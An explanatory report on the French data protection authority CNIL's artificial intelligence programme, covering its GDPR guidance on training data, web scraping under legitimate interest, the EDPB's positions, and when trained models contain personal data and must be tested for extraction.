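# The CNIL's work on artificial intelligence, data protection and generative AI

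## The CNIL and its AI programme since 2023

The Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL) is France's data protection authority. It enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law on handling information about people, and has run a programme on artificial intelligence since 2023. The programme's main result so far is a set of thirteen how-to sheets on building AI systems that comply with the GDPR. Developers of large AI models copy huge amounts of text and images from the web, much of it by or about people who never agreed to this. The EU adopted the GDPR in 2016, years before ChatGPT, and most of the CNIL's work on AI has consisted of working out how the regulation's general rules apply to this practice.

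### The authority

The French parliament created the CNIL by a law of 6 January 1978, from which the authority takes its name. It is an independent administrative authority, which the state funds but whose decisions ministers do not direct. According to the CNIL's *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026), its governing college has eighteen members, of whom six come from the high courts, four are members of parliament, and the rest are experts or delegates of other public bodies. The college meets once a week and spends a good part of each meeting on bills and decrees on which the government wants the CNIL's opinion.

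In 2025 the CNIL dealt with 1,351 requests for advice, gave 90 opinions on draft legislation, carried out 323 inspections and imposed 83 sanctions, with fines of about €487 million. The total for fines is a poor guide to its activity on AI, because €475 million came from two decisions on a single day in September, against Google and the clothing retailer Shein, over advertising and online trackers. A separate panel within the CNIL's college, the *formation restreinte*, is responsible for sanctions, and the president of the CNIL cannot chair it.

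Parliament gave the CNIL the power to impose fines in 2004. Since May 2018, the GDPR has capped these fines at €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and at half that for less serious breaches.

### The parts of the GDPR that matter for AI

Personal data means any information relating to a living person who can be identified, either directly or by combining details. A name or a photograph counts, and so does a forum post under a pseudonym if someone could trace it to its writer. Information remains personal data after it is published, so a company that copies a CV from an open web page into a training set is processing personal data.

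The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, and it is responsible for compliance. AI often involves several controllers in succession. For example, one company assembles a dataset, another trains a model on it, and a third builds a product around the model.

Two of the controller's duties are particularly difficult to apply to AI development. Under purpose limitation, the controller must set a specific purpose when it collects data, and may not later use the data in a way incompatible with that purpose. But a developer of a general-purpose model does not know at training time what people will use it for. Under data minimisation, the controller may process only the data it needs for the purpose, but models tend to improve with more training data.

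Finally, all processing needs a legal basis, and Article 6 of the GDPR has six of them:

- the person's consent;
- a contract with the person that makes the processing necessary;
- a legal obligation on the controller;
- the protection of someone's life;
- a task in the public interest or the exercise of official authority;
- the legitimate interest of the controller or of someone else, provided the person's own interests and rights do not outweigh it.

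A company that trains on web pages has no contract with the people who appear in them and cannot realistically ask them all for consent, so it usually relies on legitimate interest.

### A small service and a plan in four strands

The CNIL's work on AI predates ChatGPT. It published a report on the ethics of algorithms in 2017, and a first set of explanatory texts and a self-assessment guide in 2022. On 26 January 2023, the CNIL (2023) announced an AI department within its technology directorate, with a staff of five that included lawyers and specialised engineers. The department was to build expertise on privacy risks, prepare for the EU's AI Act (then still a draft), maintain contacts with universities and start-ups, and help colleagues who handle complaints. Five months earlier, a study by the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court and the government's legal adviser, had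 recommended giving the CNIL more resources and making it a supervisor of AI systems.

Three years later, the AI service has six people. The CNIL had 303 posts at the end of 2025, up from 288 in 2023, and a budget of €30.2 million, of which €26 million went on salaries. The service therefore accounts for about 2% of posts, but this somewhat understates the CNIL's work on AI, because lawyers in the advisory directorate write much of the guidance with the service. Marie-Laure Denis, the CNIL's president, writes in the annual report that the service will need reinforcement, but the state granted the CNIL no new posts for 2026.

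The programme dates from 16 May 2023, less than six months after the release of ChatGPT. The CNIL's action plan, *Artificial intelligence* (2023), groups its work into four strands.

One aim of the CNIL's AI programme was to understand how AI systems work and how they affect people. The CNIL listed its questions, including what happens to the data users type into a chatbot and how to protect public web pages from automated copying. Its in-house laboratory, LINC, published a dossier on generative AI that explained the technology behind chatbots, set out the legal and ethical problems, and described experiments with the tools.

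A second strand of the plan was to guide AI development. Many organisations had told the CNIL that they did not know how the GDPR applied to training. In the plan, the CNIL promised recommendations on topics such as how to state a purpose for a general-purpose model and how to divide responsibility between those who build a dataset and those who use it. The how-to sheets came out of this strand.

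Under the third, support for innovators, the CNIL runs what it calls a sandbox. The name suggests a space where the rules are off, but participants get no exemption from the GDPR. They get legal and technical advice on a real project, and the CNIL then publishes the lessons for everyone else. Earlier rounds had taken twelve projects in health and ten in education. The next call, which the CNIL's *Artificial intelligence* dates to July 2023, offered three places for AI in public services. The CNIL first selected four projects, and in its annual report it counts three that received support in 2024:

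- "Conseils Personnalisés", from the national employment agency France Travail;
- "Ekonom IA", from Nantes Métropole, the authority for the Nantes urban area;
- "PRIV-IA", with the Paris transport operator RATP.

The sandbox teams worked on how to assemble a training database, how to limit the personal data in a generative system, how to use a new form of video capture, and what counts as meaningful human intervention when software helps to make a decision. The CNIL published its summary of the work in April 2025. Human intervention concerns a system in use, so the CNIL addressed deployment in the sandbox some time before it did so in its general guidance.

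The last strand, auditing and control, covered "augmented" cameras (video surveillance with AI analysis), the use of AI against benefit fraud, and complaints already lodged against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

### The thirteen how-to sheets

The CNIL wrote the sheets in batches over almost two years:

- In October 2023 it opened a two-month public consultation on the first drafts.
- In April 2024 it published the first final batch, with an English version on 7 June. These sheets take a developer through the opening decisions of a project: which legal regime applies, what the purpose is, who the controller is, which legal basis to choose, whether reuse of existing data is lawful, and when to carry out an impact assessment (a written analysis of the risks to people). They also deal with data protection in the design of the system and in the collection of data.
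- In June 2024 it began a second consultation, on the next group of drafts.
- In February 2025 it published two recommendations, on informing people and on their rights over their data.
- In June 2025 came its recommendation on legitimate interest, including the case of web scraping.
- On 22 July 2025 it finished the series with texts on data annotation (the labelling of training examples), on security during development, and on when a trained model itself falls under the GDPR. With them it issued a summary and a checklist.

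The first consultation drew 43 contributions, according to the CNIL's *AI* (2024). Companies and other profit-making organisations sent 29, non-profit bodies seven, individuals four and public institutions three. So the people whose data end up in training sets were thinly represented, at least in numbers. In response to the contributions, the CNIL amended its drafts on scraping tools, on impact assessments and on how the sheets fit with the AI Act. It left the harder questions that contributors raised, on legitimate interest and people's rights, for the second batch.

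All thirteen sheets concern development, the stage at which someone gathers data and trains a system. In January 2023, the CNIL had already excluded the "production phase", when a system is in use, from its first work programme, explaining that organisations kept asking whether they could lawfully build training databases. The head of its economic affairs service gives another reason in the CNIL's annual report: the authority believes that systems protect people's freedoms better when their designers take data protection into account from the start. This is reasonable, since a developer can leave data out of a training set far more easily than remove its traces from a finished model. But far more organisations buy AI than build it, and texts for developers answer only some of the questions that a clinic or an employer has when choosing a ready-made tool.

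In its January 2023 programme, the CNIL also reserved trained models for separate work. It covered them only in its last sheets, published in July 2025. By then, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where national authorities agree common positions, had issued its December 2024 opinion on AI models.

The sheets are non-binding recommendations (soft law) that explain how the CNIL interprets the GDPR. Departing from them is not in itself illegal, and to fine a developer the CNIL would have to prove a breach of the GDPR itself. But the CNIL also inspects developers, and one that can show it followed the sheets is in a much better position than one that has to defend its own interpretation.

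The CNIL's interpretation is not final either, because those affected can challenge its recommendations in court. In June 2020 the Conseil d'État annulled a passage of the CNIL's guidelines on cookies, ruling that the CNIL could not use soft law to impose a general ban on "cookie walls", which shut out visitors who refuse trackers. The Conseil d'État rarely rules against the CNIL, and in 2025 it upheld the authority in 97.5% of its 80 rulings on CNIL decisions of all kinds. That percentage is weak evidence of how well the guidance would stand up in court, because most of the challenges brought that year came from people whose complaints the CNIL had closed, and only six concerned decisions of the full college, such as recommendations.

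### The turn to deployment

In *AI* (2025), the announcement that accompanied the last sheets, the CNIL said it would move on to particular sectors. It had just published two sets of questions and answers for schools, one for teachers and one for those who run the schools. It was working with the health authorities and had begun talks with employers, unions and software makers about AI in the workplace. It also promised recommendations in the second half of 2025 on who is responsible for what, from model designer to integrator, including for models that are not anonymous because someone could still extract personal data from them.

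According to Digital Watch's *French data protection authority sets out 2026 GDPR and AI guidance agenda*, the CNIL planned to finish its work on AI in the workplace and in health in 2026, and to start work on the transcription and analysis tools found in call centres and videoconferencing software. It also planned practical material for data protection officers, who oversee compliance inside an organisation. The programme, which the CNIL described as indicative, again included the non-anonymous models, which means the CNIL had missed its late 2025 date for them.

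The health-care guide is the largest text on deployment so far. The CNIL wrote it with the Haute Autorité de santé (HAS), the public body that certifies French hospitals. The HAS had added AI criteria to its hospital certification and then set up a working group led jointly with the CNIL, according to *Guide HAS/CNIL* (2026) by AP-HP, the Paris hospital group. The two authorities consulted on a draft from 5 March to 16 April 2026. They had meant to finish in the second quarter, according to Mondaq's *The CNIL and the French National Authority for Health join forces*, but adopted the guide only on 18 November (Frapin, 2026, *IA en santé*) and published it on 27 November. The draft in the CNIL's consultation form (2026) had twelve sheets, the last of them on generative AI, and the final version has eleven.

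These sheets cover the use of an AI system in a hospital or a doctor's practice, from the purchase contract and staff training to the end of its use. They apply whether or not the system is a medical device. Teston (2026), in *IA en santé*, reports that each sheet sets out the existing legal framework and gives practical advice, some of it marked as a priority.

The two authorities see no general duty to obtain a patient's specific consent every time a professional uses AI, but they recommend informing patients and getting their agreement before any voice or video recording or photograph. This matters most for software that drafts notes from the audio of a consultation, because the doctor now has to plan how to ask for that agreement.

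The guide creates no new obligations, although some press coverage might give that impression. Loupia (2026), in *La HAS et la CNIL listent les obligations des cabinets médicaux*, writes that a doctor in private practice must check a tool's CE marking (the manufacturer's declaration that the tool meets EU requirements), train in its use and validate each decision made with its help. These duties come from existing rules, which the HAS and the CNIL have gathered from scattered texts.

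By early December 2026, the guide was the only major item of the year's AI programme that had clearly appeared. The CNIL had released the results of a survey on the role of data protection officers in September, but these fall short of practical material for them. The English-language news list in the CNIL's *Artificial intelligence* runs to 20 November 2026, and its latest entries include no recommendation on AI at work, transcription tools in call centres or non-anonymous models. This is weak evidence that none existed, because the English list can lag well behind the French one. For example, the sheet on secure development was final in July 2025 but is dated 5 January 2026 in the English list.

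## Legitimate interest and web scraping for AI training

Developers seldom rely on consent to train on web pages, because too many people appear in them to ask each one. Common Crawl, a non-profit that publishes copies of web pages for anyone to use, visits about two billion pages a month, according to *S’opposer à la collecte de données par des robots moissonneurs*, a dossier from the CNIL's laboratory (Darous, 2026). Publishing a blog post does not count as consent to its use in training, because the GDPR requires consent to be specific and informed.

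The CNIL still considers consent the best legal basis in many cases where a company collects data directly from people who can refuse without losing anything (*AI system development*, 2026). The usual alternative is legitimate interest. *Relying on the legal basis of legitimate interests* (2026), the English version of the CNIL's June 2025 sheet, sets three conditions for using it: the interest must be legitimate, the processing must be necessary for it, and the effect on people must not be disproportionate.

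The CNIL consulted on its drafts between June and October 2024 and received 62 contributions, which it answered in its *Synthèse des contributions* (2025). Companies, trade bodies, and law and consulting firms sent 43 of them, and civil-society associations sent three.

CIPL (2024), a think tank with corporate members, supported the CNIL's preference for legitimate interest, but civil-society representatives objected to using it as the default. They wanted the CNIL to require consent, and argued that data from users who had agreed would be enough to train models. The CNIL replied that the GDPR does not rank the legal bases. In its view, a developer needs consent only if it cannot meet the conditions for legitimate interest, or if another law requires it. For example, the EU's Digital Markets Act can require the largest platforms to get consent before they combine personal data from different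 services.

This is a good answer on the law, since Article 6 of the GDPR sets out alternative legal bases, but it doesn't address the factual claim. If data from consenting users were enough to train a good model, scraping everyone else's data would be unnecessary and would not qualify as a legitimate interest, which requires the processing to be necessary.

### A lawful and precisely stated interest

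The interest is the broader benefit that the developer or someone else hopes to gain, while the purpose is the specific reason for using the data. The CNIL presumes that an interest is legitimate if it is clearly lawful, precisely stated, and real rather than speculative. The interests it accepts include scientific research, a chatbot that helps users, fraud detection and product improvement. It rejects an interest in a system that is unrelated to the organisation's activities or that nobody could lawfully deploy.

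Commercial interests also count as legitimate, provided they are lawful and the processing is necessary and proportionate. The CNIL made this explicit in the final sheet after contributors pointed out that EU authorities disagreed about it. Some contributors also feared that the "real and present" test would block research and new lines of business, and the CNIL assured them that it would not.

Companies that build AI models asked whether "developing a general-purpose model" could count as a legitimate interest, whatever people later did with the model. Researchers and civil-society representatives thought the phrase far too vague. The CNIL now recommends that the developer also state the objective, in particular whether it is commercial, public or scientific, and whether it is internal or external to the organisation. This requirement constrains developers little, since a company could apparently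 satisfy it by writing that it is developing a general-purpose model to sell to other businesses. However, the CNIL gives a broadly defined interest less weight when balancing it against people's rights.

### Necessity

Processing is necessary if it can achieve the interest and no less intrusive method would do so. The developer should therefore consider whether anonymised or synthetic (artificially generated) data would work and, among techniques that give similar results, choose the one that uses the least personal data. In its checklist *Développement des systèmes d’IA* (2025), the CNIL asks developers to document, where relevant, why they need machine learning, and deep learning in particular.

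The CNIL allows developers to train on very large datasets if they have selected the data to train the model well and left out personal data they do not need. One contributor argued that using large volumes of data for "AI development" could never rest on legitimate interest, and others complained that the condition was too imprecise to apply. In response, the CNIL added that developers must take account of technical progress, since new methods may need less personal data.

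The necessity condition restricts narrow systems more than general ones. The developer of a fraud detector can explain why it does not need people's holiday photographs. The CNIL measures necessity against the interest pursued, so if nobody knows what a model will be used for, almost any text might turn out to be useful. Several contributors raised this difficulty with the duty to delete "irrelevant" data from the training set of a general-purpose model. The CNIL kept the duty and offered a fallback for part of the problem. A developer that cannot filter out a category of data, such as data about children, must avoid the kinds of site where that data is concentrated.

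### The balance against people's rights

The developer weighs the benefits of the system, for itself and for others, against the harm to the people whose data is used. The CNIL gives the example of a voice recognition system that helps people with disabilities fill in administrative forms. It also cites a company's tool against online property fraud, which serves the public's interest in reducing fraud as well as the company's commercial interest. A commercial interest that benefits only the company weighs less. Some contributors said this distinction is blurred, because companies fund public research and commercial products can benefit many people. The CNIL's test partly addresses this objection because it considers who benefits. But developers make the assessment themselves, and most are likely to conclude that their product benefits others.

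The harms include data breaches, the difficulty of getting data out of a trained model, and the sense of being watched. The developer must also consider some harms that arise only when the system is used, such as a model repeating personal data from its training set or generating fake pornographic images of a real person. Several contributors wanted to leave these to whoever deploys the system. The CNIL refused where the risk comes from development, as with discrimination caused by an unrepresentative dataset, though it accepts that a developer cannot foresee everything.

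Safeguards beyond those the GDPR already requires can help a developer pass the balancing test. Developers can replace names with pseudonyms soon after collection, remove duplicates so that the model memorises less, or let people object without giving a reason. None is compulsory in itself, but a developer may fail the test without some of them.

#### Reasonable expectations

The CNIL asks whether the use of the data would surprise people. If a company reuses its own users' data, the answer depends on its relationship with them, their privacy settings and the nature of the service. Clients of an online coaching service expect confidentiality, so a platform that wants to train a chatbot on their conversations needs their consent.

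For data already online, the CNIL considers how public the page is, the kind of site, the type of publication, any relationship between the person and the developer, and any restrictions the site sets. It drew on the EDPB's December 2024 opinion on AI models for these criteria. It generally considers that people may know others can reuse what they post, but cannot expect this in every situation or for every type of data.

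Many contributors argued that people could not have expected AI training, since they had no way of knowing about it before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Someone might expect a search engine to index a page, but not a stranger to put it in a training set. One contributor disagreed, saying such training is within people's expectations, particularly since ChatGPT. The CNIL replied that developers must assess expectations case by case, and it added criteria and examples to the sheet.

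That reply does not answer the objection, because the CNIL's listed criteria do not include the date of a post, which is what distinguishes a forum message from 2009 from one written in 2025. People's awareness today might make up for this if they could still delete what they wrote, but many have forgotten their old accounts or lost access to them.

#### Whether the balance can be met at this scale

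Some contributors thought the scale of AI training made the balancing test impossible to pass. The CNIL answered that no general conclusion was possible either way, and added worked examples.

In one example that is unlikely to pass the legitimate interest test, a developer collects images indiscriminately for an image generator, does not exclude pornographic sites, takes no steps against memorisation, and describes its purpose as "the provision of new services". In another example, which "may generally" pass, the developer of a text generator uses only open sources where people have manifestly made the content public. The developer also respects copyright, limits memorisation and problematic outputs, helps people exercise their rights, and names its sources in its privacy policy.

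The second example is evidence that some generative models can pass, but we can infer little from it about training on the web at large, where other people write much of the text about a person. The CNIL's wording is also inconsistent. Two contributors said that developers could not technically restrict scraping to data that people had "manifestly made public". The CNIL agreed that the phrase might be too restrictive and replaced it with "freely accessible" data in the scraping sheet, but the stricter phrase remains in the example. A developer that follows the looser recommendation therefore cannot be sure that the example applies to it.

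### The rules for scraping

The CNIL sets out the dangers of scraping in *The legal basis of legitimate interest* (2026), the English version of its second June 2025 sheet. Scrapers gather huge amounts of data about huge numbers of people, including children, and people find it hard to get the data erased. Scrapers may also infringe copyright or break other laws. People who feel watched may censor themselves, even on services they need in daily life.

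Several contributors wanted scraping banned, but the CNIL maintained that it is not prohibited in itself and that its legality depends on how a company does it. The CNIL has also called for specific legislation, notably in a December 2022 opinion on the "Polygraphe" project. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *Development of an AI system*, reads this as a call for rules on scraping by public authorities. This reading fits the CNIL's record, since the regulator has considered some scraping by authorities to detect offences unlawful without a legal framework, but has accepted searches for leaked information under strict safeguards.

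Until there is such a law, the CNIL derives a set of mandatory measures from the GDPR, mainly from data minimisation. As Hogan Lovells lists them, the developer must:

- define precise collection criteria in advance;
- filter out categories of data it does not need, such as bank or location data;
- where it cannot filter, exclude whole types of site, such as those used mainly by minors or those that by their nature contain sensitive data;
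- delete irrelevant data as soon as it identifies them;
- exclude sites that clearly object to scraping through a robots.txt file (which tells automated visitors which pages to leave alone) or a CAPTCHA (a test meant to keep robots out).

The CNIL made the last of these mandatory after the consultation, reasoning that both tools are widespread and express a clear objection. It still only recommends respecting a site's terms of use, except where they bind the developer by contract. One contributor had argued that scrapers could not in practice detect objections in terms of use. But the CNIL's summary of the sheets lists these terms among the restrictions that put scraping outside people's reasonable expectations. A developer that ignores them may therefore fail the balancing test even if it complies with every mandatory measure.

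Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing sensitive data, such as data on health, religion or political opinions, unless an exception applies, and legitimate interest is not an exception. Yet no developer who scrapes the web can be certain of avoiding such data. The CNIL relies on a 2019 ruling of the EU Court of Justice on search engines, *GC and Others*, which applied the prohibition only within the operator's "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". By analogy, the CNIL does not treat accidental collection as unlawful if the developer took precautions and deletes the sensitive data as soon as it becomes aware of them.

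Critics replied that the court had been influenced by search engines' role in informing the public, a role that AI training does not play. One civil-society association added that developers cannot tell sensitive data from the rest, and so should not scrape personal data on a large scale until they can. The CNIL kept its interpretation and clarified the duty to delete, but did not explain how a developer could become aware of a sensitive sentence among billions.

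Beyond the mandatory measures, the CNIL recommends additional safeguards, which a developer may need depending on the risks:

- a default exclusion list of especially intrusive sites, such as health forums, pornographic sites and genealogical databases;
- the exclusion of sites that object to scraping by any means, including in their terms of use;
- a limit to content that anyone can read without an account, and that people know they are making public;
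- wide publicity about the collection and people's rights, for instance through articles, social media and a list of the scraped sites;
- a right to object before collection, without giving reasons, and a reasonable delay before training starts;
- anonymisation, or failing that pseudonymisation, immediately after collection;
- a bar on linking data about the same person through identifiers, unless the developer can show that it needs to.

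The right to object is the hardest of these to put into practice. People who post on a site have no control over its robots.txt file, which belongs to the publisher. Darous, who works in the CNIL's AI service, writes that such tools are fallible and work by page or type of content, and that nobody has yet built a method for individuals. Several contributors suggested a public opt-out register modelled on Bloctel, the French list for refusing telephone sales calls. The CNIL has only encouraged developers to find technical solutions. It also suspended its plan for a voluntary register of organisations that scrape for AI, after many likely registrants opposed it. People who want to object must therefore first find out for themselves who has their data.

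#### The KASPR fine

The CNIL had fined a company for scraping before it published these sheets. On 5 December 2024 it fined KASPR €240,000, as it announced in *Aspiration de données*. KASPR sells a browser extension that gives customers the professional contact details of people whose LinkedIn profiles they visit. It built its database from LinkedIn and other sites, such as directories of domain names. The CNIL fined KASPR partly because it had collected the contact details of users who had chosen to limit who could see those details.

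Under the criteria in the 2025 sheet, KASPR clearly violated reasonable expectations, since people who hide their contact details from strangers do not expect a company to sell those details to strangers. But the case did not concern AI training. KASPR sold details about identified people, whereas a language model developer usually has no use for any particular person's telephone number. The case is good evidence that the CNIL will enforce privacy settings against scrapers, but much weaker evidence of how it would treat a training set of pages that anyone could read.

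#### An invented example

Suppose a firm in Lyon wants to scrape forty public forums on cooking, travel and home repairs to train a French-language assistant that it will sell to businesses.

The firm has a lawful commercial interest, which it can state precisely as developing an assistant that writes and answers questions in everyday French for business customers. To test necessity, it runs a small trial and finds that an assistant trained on out-of-copyright books and synthetic dialogues sounds stilted. It therefore has a reason to use forum posts, but none to keep user profiles, email addresses or telephone numbers, so it filters these out.

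The firm's interest carries only modest weight in the balancing test, because the benefit goes mostly to itself and its customers. It excludes six forums that block robots, two that require an account, one used mainly by teenagers and three whose terms of use forbid scraping. It also publishes the list of remaining forums, replaces usernames with random codes, and waits three months before training so that people can object. With these measures, it would probably pass the test. The old posts are the weakest point, and the firm could strengthen its case by leaving out everything written before 2023.

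Now suppose the firm also scrapes a forum where patients discuss their illnesses. Its interest is the same, and it may even argue that the posts would make the assistant more useful. But the firm should leave the forum out. Many of the posts contain health data, so it would also need an exception under Article 9. It cannot call the collection accidental, because it chose a site that consists of such data. The exception for data manifestly made public requires a clear and deliberate act by the person concerned, and a mother who describes her son's epilepsy cannot perform that act for him.

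### The Dutch reading and the European draft

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, was much stricter. It held that a purely commercial interest could not be a legitimate interest, and its May 2024 guidance concluded that scraping by companies and private individuals was almost always illegal. Under this interpretation, the firm in Lyon would fail the first condition, whatever safeguards it adopted.

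In October 2024, the EU Court of Justice rejected the Dutch data protection authority's view that a purely commercial interest cannot be legitimate. The case, *Tennisbond*, concerned the Dutch tennis association's sharing of members' data with sponsors, and the CNIL cites the ruling in its sheet. An authority can no longer dismiss a scraper's interest just because it is commercial. However, the case did not concern scraping, so a strict authority can still find that a scraper fails on necessity, the balancing test or sensitive data.

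The EDPB is now trying to settle a common position. On 7 July 2026 it adopted a draft, the *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), and took comments on it from 8 July to 30 October. A final version by early December would be unusually quick. The July draft still cites the October 2024 consultation version of the EDPB's guidelines on legitimate interest.

The draft is close to the CNIL's position. The EDPB uses the same three conditions, considers consent unlikely to work, and repeats almost word for word the CNIL's example of a text generator that passes. It adds that the absence of a robots.txt file does not amount to consent. It also gives an example in which people can reasonably expect scraping for AI because the platform is open to all, does not prohibit scraping, and tells its users that it may happen. It goes slightly further than the CNIL on old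 posts by suggesting limits based on time periods, but only as an optional safeguard.

The EDPB is more cautious about sensitive data. It accepts that the search-engine ruling can be relevant to scraping, but only if four conditions hold:

- the processing has relevant similarities with that of a search engine;
- any sensitive data are incidental and residual;
- the developer cannot readily tell whether sensitive data are present, and so cannot prevent their collection;
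- the developer takes measures to stop the data from spreading.

These measures continue after training, with output filters and constant monitoring. The similarity to a search engine is likely to be the most disputed point, because a search engine directs people to a source page, while a language model usually generates new text. If the EDPB keeps this condition and authorities apply it strictly, the CNIL's more lenient approach to accidental collection may not last.

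Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) criticises the draft more broadly. It argues that the EDPB openly admits that developers may not know what they have collected and cannot easily make a model unlearn it, but does not always adjust its requirements accordingly. The same criticism applies to the CNIL's requirement that developers delete sensitive data when they discover it. Major changes to the draft still look unlikely. *Web scraping for generative AI is subject to the GDPR*, a commentary from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, predicts small but possibly important clarifications within the same structure.

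## Personal data inside trained models and people's rights over it

After training, a developer can delete the pages it scraped and keep the model. Whether the GDPR applies to that model depends on whether it contains personal data. A model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts until they capture statistical patterns in the data. Although no single parameter is a person's address, the model may still output an address that was in its training data.

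### Memorisation

A model has memorised training data if someone can extract that data from it. The most visible form is regurgitation, where a generative model produces text or images almost identical to its training examples. The CNIL's *Un outil pour explorer la généalogie des modèles d’IA en source ouverte* describes well-known cases. The image generator Stable Diffusion produced a near copy of a picture in its training set when given the caption of a news photograph of the actress Emma Watson. A version of ChatGPT reproduced New York Times articles almost word for word and gave out a person's name, address and telephone number.

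A model can also leak personal data without reproducing records from its training set. In a membership inference attack, the attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training set, for instance because the model is unusually confident about it. The CNIL's *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026), the English version of its July 2025 sheet, gives the example of a model that predicts lung cancer risk from patients' location, medical history and habits. If few of the patients come from one district, an attacker might use the model's scores to learn whether one of them has cancer.

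Models tend to memorise duplicated and unusual records first, so the risk is higher for the people in those records. Extracting personal data from a model also takes skill, and the CNIL notes that stealing the training data through an ordinary software flaw may be easier.

### When a model counts as anonymous

In September 2024 the Irish data protection authority asked the EDPB whether a finished model always counts as anonymous, which would put it outside the GDPR. The EDPB replied in December, in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous and that national authorities have to decide case by case.

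Some models, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, cannot be anonymous because of their purpose. The EDPB considers any other model anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, there is an "insignificant" likelihood that someone will extract their data directly from the parameters or obtain it, deliberately or by accident, by querying the model. Authorities must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and available technology. They may therefore expect more testing of a model that anyone can download than of one that only a few employees can use.

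Neither the EDPB nor the CNIL has set a numerical threshold for "insignificant", so a developer and an authority could disagree about the same test results. The developer has to prove that the model is anonymous. If its documentation does not convince the authority, the authority can find that the developer breached its duty to demonstrate compliance.

The CNIL's *Questionnaire sur l'application du RGPD aux modèles d'IA* (2025), a summary of its consultation, records the objection that attackers can hardly tell when an extraction has succeeded. A model that outputs a telephone number may have invented it. This uncertainty makes some attacks less useful, but an attacker can often check the result, for example by calling the number. The EDPB also counts inaccurate information about a person as personal data if someone can get it out of the model.

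### When the training was unlawful

If a developer had no valid legal basis for training, for instance because it failed the legitimate interest test, an authority can fine it or order it to delete part of the dataset. If partial deletion is not possible, the authority can order the deletion of the whole dataset or of the model, provided this is proportionate. It may consider that the developer could retrain the model instead.

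The effect on later use of the model depends on who uses it and whether it still contains personal data:

- If the developer itself uses a model that contains personal data, the authority decides case by case whether the original breach makes the later use unlawful. The breach counts against the developer in any new balancing test.
- If another company uses such a model, the authority looks at whether that company made appropriate checks, for example on where the data came from and whether a court or regulator had already found a breach.
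- If the developer has made the model anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to its operation, and the earlier breach does not affect it.

Under the rule for anonymous models, a company could scrape data unlawfully and keep a profitable product, although authorities can still penalise the scraping. Few large language models are likely to benefit from the rule, because the CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) treats those trained on public sources as generally containing personal data, especially about public figures.

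### How a developer tests its model

Under the CNIL's July 2025 sheet, anyone who trains a model on personal data must analyse whether the GDPR applies to the result. The developer starts by looking for signs of memorisation:

- training data that identify people precisely, such as names, faces or dates of birth;
- rare or duplicated records;
- a large number of parameters for the amount of training data;
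- overfitting, where the model follows its training examples too closely;
- no formal privacy guarantee in the training method, such as differential privacy, which adds noise to limit the influence of any single record;
- personal data in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a task;
- a function that generates content resembling the training data;
- published attacks that succeeded against similar models.

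A single sign can be enough to make attack tests necessary, and a model with no signs may still be unsafe. The CNIL expects most developers to need tests, including anyone who trains a language model on unmodified web text.

The developer then attacks its own model, starting with the easiest methods. If a simple prompt extracts personal data, the model is not anonymous. The developer can stop there and assume that every type of data in the training set is equally easy to extract, or it can try harder attacks to find out how exposed each type is. The CNIL's example is a hospital that trains a language model on public text and then fine-tunes it on pseudonymised medical reports. Simple prompts extract some of the public text. The hospital has good reason to continue testing, because it will need much stronger safeguards if the medical reports can be extracted too.

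If every attack fails, the developer knows only that the model resists those attacks, so it should repeat the analysis as attack techniques improve. If someone later extracts personal data from the model, the developer may have to notify the CNIL of a data breach within 72 hours, and the CNIL may require it to retrain or withdraw the model. The developer may escape liability if its analysis was sufficient, it could not have foreseen the technique used, and it responded properly.

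#### PANAME

These tests are expensive, and each laboratory codes them differently. In June 2025 the CNIL began PANAME (Privacy Auditing of AI Models), a project to build a shared software library for them. *PANAME* (CNIL, 2025) lists the partners: ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency; PEReN, the state's centre of expertise on digital platforms; and IPoP, a privacy project within a cybersecurity research programme led by the computer science institute Inria. The CNIL (2026) gave the project 18 months, until about December 2026, and plans to make all or part of the library open source.

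PANAME should let a small company run some extraction tests cheaply and let a regulator compare results between models. Extracting personal data with the library would be strong evidence that the GDPR applies to a model, but failing to extract any would be much weaker evidence that the GDPR doesn't apply, because the library covers only certain attacks.

### Systems built on a model that is not anonymous

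Most people use a model through a system, which is the product built around it, including the interface, filters and any attached databases. A provider whose model contains personal data may still be able to build a system whose use falls outside the GDPR. It must ensure that users cannot reach or copy the model by any means they are reasonably likely to use. It can also restrict who has access, filter the outputs or make them less precise, and monitor for attacks. The CNIL requires attack tests in every such case, and it recommends that the provider give customers enough documentation to check that the system's use falls outside the GDPR.

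According to the CNIL's decision diagrams (2025), the exemption does not cover the model inside the system. The model remains subject to the GDPR, so its provider still has duties towards the people whose data it contains. A clinic that buys the system may be free of those duties, but the GDPR still applies to the patient details its doctors type in.

### Telling people

People can exercise their rights only if they know someone has their data. A developer that collects data directly from people must inform them at that moment. If it gets the data elsewhere, it normally has at most a month to inform them individually.

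The CNIL's *Informing data subjects* (2026) allows a general public notice, such as a page on the developer's website, where contacting people individually would take disproportionate effort. A company that reuses its customers' data and has their email addresses must write to them. A company that scrapes comments without collecting the commenters' pseudonyms usually need not, because it would have to gather more personal data to find them. For names and other directly identifying data, the developer has to weigh the effort against the risk. The number of people involved does not by itself determine whether a general notice is enough. Such a notice will usually be enough for a language model trained lawfully on harmless data from many sites, where people must know that the data are public.

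A developer that used only a few sources must generally name them, while one that used many can list categories, such as press sites or discussion forums, perhaps with a few main examples. If the model has memorised personal data, the developer must also tell people so, and the CNIL recommends explaining the risk of regurgitation and how to report any instances.

The CNIL wants such notices to help people anticipate whether a developer has their data. A category like "discussion forums" helps very little, because someone who posted on a forum in 2012 cannot tell whether the developer scraped that one. Publishing the addresses of the scraped pages would help much more, but the CNIL treats this only as good practice.

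### Finding one person in a model

The GDPR gives people the right to see their data, correct it, object to its use and, in certain cases, have it erased. These rights apply to the training set and to any model that is not anonymous.

A developer does not have to keep names in its training set just to answer requests. If it can show that it cannot identify the person making a request, it may say so, but it must let them supply more information, such as a username or a web page address.

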